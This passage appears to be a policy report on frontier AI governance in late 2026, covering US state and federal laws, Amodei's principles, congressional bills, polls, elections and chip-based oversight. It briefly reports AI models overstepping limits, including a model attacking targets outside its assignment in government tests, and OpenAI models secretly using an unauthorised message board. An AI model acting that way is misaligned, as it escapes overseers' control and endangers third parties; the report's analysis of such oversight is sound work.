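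### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework and send summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

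The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, but cannot use SB 53 to halt a model. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. Bad publicity or a lawsuit based on a company's disclosures might be a stronger deterrent.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November, WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The version the legislature first passed prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. New York will set up an office to oversee developers and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

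Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. In its original form, it would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, so these organisations could not have stopped a release either. The defence would have rewarded developers for accepting outside checks, but made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation.

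State laws that grant no power to halt anything can still supply information that a government would need before using such a power. The quality of this information depends partly on the companies' good faith. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and uses another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, to guide what it does. He doubts that a law could specify a risk report well enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming it easily.

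The larger threat to state AI laws comes from the federal government. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block these laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.

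The White House also intervened in Utah, where the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia had proposed a law much like California's. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Utah voters didn't seem to hold the proposal against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

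Companies argue that they can't reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. The CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

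The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a more concrete case at a debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that some state laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it, and that small businesses would suffer most from such conflicts. This is a good argument about rules on how AI is used, but it is much weaker for frontier safety laws, because those laws cover only a handful of rich companies, and California's and New York's are similar.

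Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks, which cross state lines, and the states to keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety. He objects to blocking state laws for even three years because that is "a lifetime in AI". His objection is strongest if Congress blocks state laws before it has a working federal law to replace them.

### Voluntary schemes in Washington

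The federal government's main instrument is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It required agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government early access to their most advanced models. Officials would have up to 30 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

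The scheme is voluntary and requires no licence, so a company could hand over a model, learn that officials considered it dangerous, and release it anyway.

The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell what the government tested for or what results would worry it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan also left out lower-cost open models. The exemption spares small developers and academics the burden of testing, and such models are usually less capable than the leading ones. But testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

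On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams for this, work with outside auditors and have an independent committee oversee the result (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

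The promises were given deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their teams, hire auditors and announce how they will check that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

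These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. They do not limit the speed of development, and each company's own committee will judge whether it has complied. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

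The US administration can act forcefully when it wants to. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and the order took effect though the company had not volunteered for it. But the US has no settled procedure for an authority to examine every frontier model and decide whether its developer may continue.

### Staff, money and access

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the British institute.

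| | Approximate amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's yearly budget | $10 million | 80 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute's yearly budget | $80 million | 10 to 11 hours |

The times are based on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They exaggerate the difference in one respect, because a regulator can test a frontier model without training one. But evaluators compete with developers for the same specialists, and need a lot of computing power to run thousands of trials with AI agents. At Anthropic alone, more than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, about as many as the British institute's whole technical staff, which the institute also puts at more than 100.

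CAISSI also has trouble keeping its leaders. Its director lost the job in April within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs the centre as well. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told Associated Press that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the president or the industry.

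The shortage of money reflects a choice about priorities. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion, 268 times what CAISSI gets, for the agency that helps defend American computer networks, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Protecting hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks is useful whoever builds the models, but the government learns little from it about what developers will build next.

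The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 people in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding and the use of AI in industry. The Office has far stronger legal powers than the other two bodies, but it has had those over general-purpose models for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them against a company that resists.

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal powers but has still had good access to a company's model. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's protections against hacking requests switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The decision to release the model remained OpenAI's, and the results appeared more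 than three weeks after the release began.

More money would not solve every problem, because evaluators still lack some of the methods they need. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. Even with a large, expert staff, a regulator that had to approve models today would sometimes approve a dangerous one or hold up a safe one.

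### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law that would cover companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News (2026) summarises them as follows:

1. Developers would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
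2. Government agencies, or third parties with a government licence, would test models and audit developers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, authorities could block its release, or its training and use inside the company, under a clear procedure.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
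5. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

Under the last rule, on capability levels, an authority would only have to show that a required safeguard was missing, whereas to block a model because of its risk to society, it would need evidence that the model was dangerous. This suits a technology whose dangers are hard to measure in advance, but it depends heavily on the officials who choose the levels and standards. If they set a level too low, they could hold back harmless and useful models.

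The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Each new model can help researchers build the next one faster, so the time between generations may shrink until people cannot study one model before it has produced another. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Even if research and training took no time, a company that waited 90 days before using each model to build the next could do so only about four times a year. With a 60-day wait it could do so six times, and with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, 26 times. The rule would matter a great deal if AI could produce a new generation in a week, but little if each one still took a year of human work.

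Companies could try to get around the wait. If it applied only to models much more capable than earlier ones, a developer might make many small improvements, each below the threshold. It could also secretly use a new model for research. Catching this would require someone inside the company who can see which models researchers are using, which is one reason for Amodei's proposal on embedded evaluators. As the previous section described, companies have so far given such evaluators less access than they promised.

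The wait would also delay benefits, so fewer patients would be cured in the meantime. On Carlsmith's figures from the introduction, a 90-day delay would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk from AI by about 0.025 to 0.25 percentage points. Benefits would probably be delayed by less than the full wait if researchers could keep using older models, as they can at Anthropic.

People who want stricter limits consider the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded that AI "too powerful for humans to control" should be banned, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. It is also unclear how long an agency would dare to extend the wait once rivals were catching up. Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but wants Amodei to explain how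 the tests and audits would constrain developers, since the major ones already test their models before release.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. One common objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry's established companies use its regulation to their own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

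Regulatory capture is a real risk, because regulators with few experts of their own have to rely on the companies' knowledge, and auditors who depend on developers for work have a reason to please them. Associated Press notes that the big developers can already limit what outside evaluators see, or do without them. But Amodei's rules would not apply to most start-ups. They could instead hurt challengers close to the frontier, which have less money for compliance than Anthropic or OpenAI. A waiting period would also set the leader back more than a follower, because the leader's model is the most useful for further research.

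Amodei's position on state law and lawsuits is also evidence against the idea that he wants to protect incumbents. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every rule. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points, though he would let Congress override the states on ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

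Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic, is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements. A national government already has the authority to make rival companies slow down together, while no body has similar authority over countries. Carlsmith thinks a company whose work might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and get certification from a neutral third party before going ahead. No law described above requires this of AI developers.

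### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any of Amodei's principles into law. The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

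The two sponsors now disagree about state law. A draft they wrote in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The July bill would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she is also adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

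The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, covers only deployment. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead with the release if the government missed its deadline. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do this work.

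That deadline prevents the agency from delaying developers indefinitely, whether out of caution or for political reasons. But it also means that a shortage of staff could lead to automatic approvals, so the agency's budget would help determine how strict the law was in practice.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit releasing superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured computer systems without permission, and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models help with AI research and broke into secured systems this summer. The bill could affect products now on sale, depending on how many of the criteria a model must meet. In that case, people who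 use those products for harmless work would lose them.

Several other proposals are less developed. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. Two more bills would allow lawsuits against the developers or operators of AI agents that hack someone. Victims could sue without waiting for a regulator, but only after the harm had occurred, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

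| Law or proposal | Could an authority stop a release? | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | No |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes, for public services | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |
| US testing framework and White House Accord | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency |
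| American AI Security Act (bill) | Yes | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei's principles (proposal) | Yes | Yes |

An emergency power like that in the FRONTIER Act is useful only if the government learns about the danger in time. OpenAI's models used an unauthorised message board for months before the company found out. The Secretary of Commerce would depend on the bill's audits and incident reports, and on staff able to understand them. The word "imminent" could also exclude a danger that builds up over several generations of models, the kind that slower development would address.

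The government could also abuse this power. A cabinet member acting for the president could halt one company's most valuable project and leave its competitors alone, so the government could use the threat of a halt to get political favours or access to the company's technology. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is already treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. The draft bill that Anthropic promoted earlier would have left the decision to a court, which protects better against abuse but takes longer and needs evidence that the government may not have.

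Restraint can concentrate power even if officials behave well. Carlsmith traces this danger mainly to collective restraint, because somebody needs the power to stop every developer that would otherwise continue. A law that allows only a few approved companies to build frontier models makes inspection easier, but leaves fewer people in control of the most powerful systems. Congress could limit the danger by requiring published reasons, court review and an expiry date for each order, though some of the evidence about a dangerous model would have to stay secret.

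None of these bills is likely to become law this year. Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The AI measure with the best chance before then concerns chip exports. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump can veto what they pass. If every member votes, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

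Some Republicans might join them, since Lawler and Obernolte have both sponsored bills that would bind developers. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members, and one of its three chairs is a Republican. But Democrats disagree about who should write the law. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take away some of their authority.

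## Public opinion, open letters and elections

Whether the new Congress passes any of these bills will depend partly on what voters want and how much they care about it. In 2026 far more Americans favoured slower AI development than opposed it, but few chose a candidate for that reason.

### What Americans tell pollsters

A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 percent of Americans think technology companies have done too little to prevent AI from harming society (NDTV, 2026). The poll surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 55 percent said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, while the rest weren't sure or didn't answer.

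The poll ended eight days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, and 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some may have favoured a slowdown because the companies seemed to want one, so support could fall if the companies change their message.

The pollsters also asked whether it mattered more for the US to make sure that AI is developed safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Seventy-three percent chose safety and 23 percent chose staying ahead. This suggests that foreign competition would not change most people's minds, but the question made safety an easy choice. As Lange reports it, the question did not mention China or say how much of its lead the US would give up for safety. A better test would ask a random half of the sample about a slowdown and the other half about a slowdown that let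 China catch up, but Lange reports no such comparison.

Jobs seem to worry even more people. NDTV writes that 84 percent see AI as a threat to American workers and presents the figure as part of the same poll, but Lange's report does not include it, so it may come from a different one. People who fear for their jobs may want retraining or limits on layoffs rather than slower research.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another September poll, in which Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned about jobs. They wanted to slow development without stopping it, which is closer to pacing than to a pause.

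Small differences in wording can change poll results considerably. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent said AI is having a negative effect on society, 11 percent said its effect is positive, and half were unsure or gave no answer. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about 60 percent of respondents to the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 people who voted in November, said AI will do more to hurt society. The AP asked about the future and surveyed only voters, so the higher figure does not show that opinion worsened between September and November.

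None of these polls covers China, where a slowdown would also need support, although the government there depends much less on public opinion.

### How much AI matters to voters

People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, so a politician deciding whether to offend a rich industry will also want to know how many votes depend on the issue.

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last in his post-election survey, with 1 percent of voters naming it as what drove their vote (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But about a quarter of voters in an AP poll called AI a "crucial" factor. Both results can be true if Cygnal's respondents had to pick one issue, because many people can consider AI important without putting it first.

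AI still ranked well below other concerns. More than half of voters in the AP poll called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living (Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026)). About 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)).

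Public opinion on AI can matter even though voters give the issue low priority. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters like these would probably not punish a politician for restraining AI, even if they might not reward one for it.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that the world might need to buy time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing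 automated AI development.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, contains a copy of the first day's list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom were anonymous. Of all the signatories on that list, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

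Statements like this are unusual evidence because the people who make them have inside knowledge and something to lose. Researchers at these companies see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does. Many own shares that would probably lose value if development slowed. When outsiders called for a pause in 2023, critics could accuse them of not understanding the technology or of envying the people building it, but neither objection works well against a company's chief scientist.

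However, the signatories gave up little by signing. They asked only for the option of a slowdown, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so most of the employees who signed did not have to defy their bosses. Andrew Trask calculated from LinkedIn staff numbers that only 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. These percentages include sales and office staff, who may know little about the research, and senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate. People who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers, or never seen the letter.

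The wording also makes it hard to tell what the signatories agree on. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or human extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people with different fears sign the same text. Among the signatories, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague said he did not favour stopping.

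Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which any laboratory that slows down alone loses out. That is true of both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, but the letter fits a stag hunt somewhat better because its signatories want tools that would let everyone slow down together. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules. Competition law is another reason to involve the government, since rivals that agree to produce less can be breaking it. One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, mentioned antitrust as an obstacle.

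In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to coordinate the pace of AI development themselves. The employees had instead asked the government to act, because companies could not do it alone. The White House accord signed later that month did not provide the tools for pacing that the employees wanted.

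### The midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. By 5 November they had gained at least 39 seats in the House, seven in the Senate and five governorships, and led narrowly in two more Senate races, according to *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026). The report attributes the result to broad dissatisfaction with Trump, particularly over his war in Iran, which had raised fuel prices. About two-thirds of voters in an AP poll said his policies had made the economy worse.

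AI appeared on the ballot mostly through measures about data centres. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests, Mills reports. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

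Candidates for governor also campaigned on the issue. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, had promised to halt construction of new data centres. Democrats who took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had campaigned for a hard line on them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

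It is difficult to say how many votes this won. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, uses an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But anger at Trump, who strongly supported data centres, could have led people both to oppose them and to vote Democratic. Abbott had also grown more sceptical of data centres before he lost, so Texans were not choosing between an enthusiast and an opponent.

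Opposing a data centre is also different from wanting to restrain frontier AI. In the August survey, 65 percent of respondents opposed data centres in their communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of water and electricity. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. A developer that used less water and paid for its own power could satisfy many opponents without training its models any more slowly.

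### Campaign money

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy, working largely through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
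| Backers include | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Primary of Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The success rates are a poor measure of money's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also avoided most of the close races in November. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

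Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost, although Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. His defeat might still frighten other legislators away from regulating AI, but it also hurt the industry's side, because Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. The withdrawal is stronger evidence of employees' influence than the letter, because the employees opposed something one of the company's leaders wanted to do.

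Political spending did not reliably get funders what they wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. It also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

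The largest pro-regulation group also depended on money from an AI company, which leaves it open to the same suspicion of regulatory capture as Amodei's proposals. Neither network opposed AI itself, so voters who wanted development to stop had no comparable funding.

### The fall in share prices

On Thursday 5 November the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.56 percent, its largest drop in 19 months. NDTV reports that among chip designers, Nvidia lost 9.3 percent and AMD 17.3 percent, and that CoreWeave lost 9.8 percent. Many commentators blamed the election, saying Democrats might slow data centre construction.

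The timing only partly fits this explanation. Investors knew on Wednesday that Democrats had won Congress, and the market as a whole rose that day. Shares in data-centre companies did fall before trading opened, but by much less than on Thursday. AI shares were also expensive, and investors had been worrying about that before the vote.

Differences between companies are more informative. Boston 25 News' *From high-flying AI stocks to tariff-hit alcohol companies* (2026) reports that companies that pay for data centres, such as Amazon, did better than their suppliers. This makes sense if investors feared that fewer data centres would be built, since suppliers would lose sales while their customers would spend less. It is weaker evidence that investors expected limits on frontier models.

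A small change in expectations can also cause a large fall in share prices. Suppose strict limits on data centres would cut a company's value by 40 percent, and investors raise their estimate of the chance of such limits from 10 to 30 percent. The shares should fall by about 8 percent, even though investors still think the limits are unlikely. Hindustan Times' *AI, defense stocks slide as clean energy shares rally* reports that analysts doubted any legislation could meaningfully stall construction.

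The fall may affect policy. Many Americans' retirement savings depend on the stock market, and AI has driven much of its growth. A politician who proposes a slowdown must now explain why it would be worth another such fall.

### From votes to laws

Besides a presidential veto, supporters of regulation face the Senate's 60-vote threshold for ending debate on most bills. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. The threshold makes it easier for an industry to block a law than for supporters to pass one. The investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV that he expects more hearings and a fight over whether Washington can override state rules, but no sweeping laws before 2029.

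The new Congress will have more members who know about AI, including the newly elected Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argues that members will now fear voters more than the industry's money. That is plausible for data centres, where opposition to them has already won elections. Members have less to fear from doing nothing about frontier training, because few voters rank AI as their top issue and even fewer can tell whether a training run is too risky.

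Local limits on data centres can take effect without action by Congress, but they are an indirect way to slow frontier AI. A company that one town turns away can build in another, and some places want the investment. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the lender OakNorth, told NDTV that data centres already under construction should keep new models coming through 2028, and that projects planned for later are at greater risk.

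## What governments could control through chips and inspection, and for how long

A government that wanted to limit frontier training directly would probably start with the chips, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them working together for months. Researchers call this approach compute governance. The United States has tried one form of it against China since 2022.

### Why chips are the usual target

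Very few firms can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle count nearly every new AI chip.

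Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s, Nvidia's widely used AI chips, draw about 10 megawatts continuously, and their cooling equipment is visible from space.

To enforce a limit, governments would have to send new chips only to monitored sites, find existing undeclared chips, and stop misuse of monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding undeclared chips is the most likely of these to fail.

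### Where to set the limit

Most proposals cap the total number of operations in a training run, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that speed, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. The table uses these assumptions to convert different limits into hardware.

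| Operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Who uses this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | Ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues; EU threshold for extra duties |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | California's threshold for its transparency law |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | Bans proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues |

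The proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set compute limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. A high limit affects only a few companies but allows more dangerous models. The strictest proposal would also monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, including those at many universities and ordinary businesses. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of a finished model, because a developer can add abilities without repeating the pretraining.

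### Finding the chips

At the start of an agreement, each country would declare its chips and where they are. Inspectors could count them and compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records. Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has located only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more research.

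Satellite images can help find undeclared sites. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Sites could be even harder to find if a government actively hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one with close to 100,000 would be hard to hide. Informants and whistleblowers might reveal a site that satellites miss, but a small site has fewer employees who could talk.

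### Checking what the chips are doing

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into three groups by the access they need. Satellites can be used without permission from the country under suspicion, while inspections require it. The third group depends on rules about the hardware itself.

Inspectors with access to a declared data centre would first check that the chips are there and that nobody has tampered with them. The operator would then hand over records of what the chips did. Inspectors could rerun random pieces of the recorded work on trusted machines and see whether the results match. They would also add up the recorded work and compare it with what the chips could have done. This comparison has to be quite precise. Under the assumptions in the table, 10,000 H100s can do about 10²⁵ operations in a month, so an operator who leaves 10 percent of that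 unexplained could have trained a model at the strictest limit.

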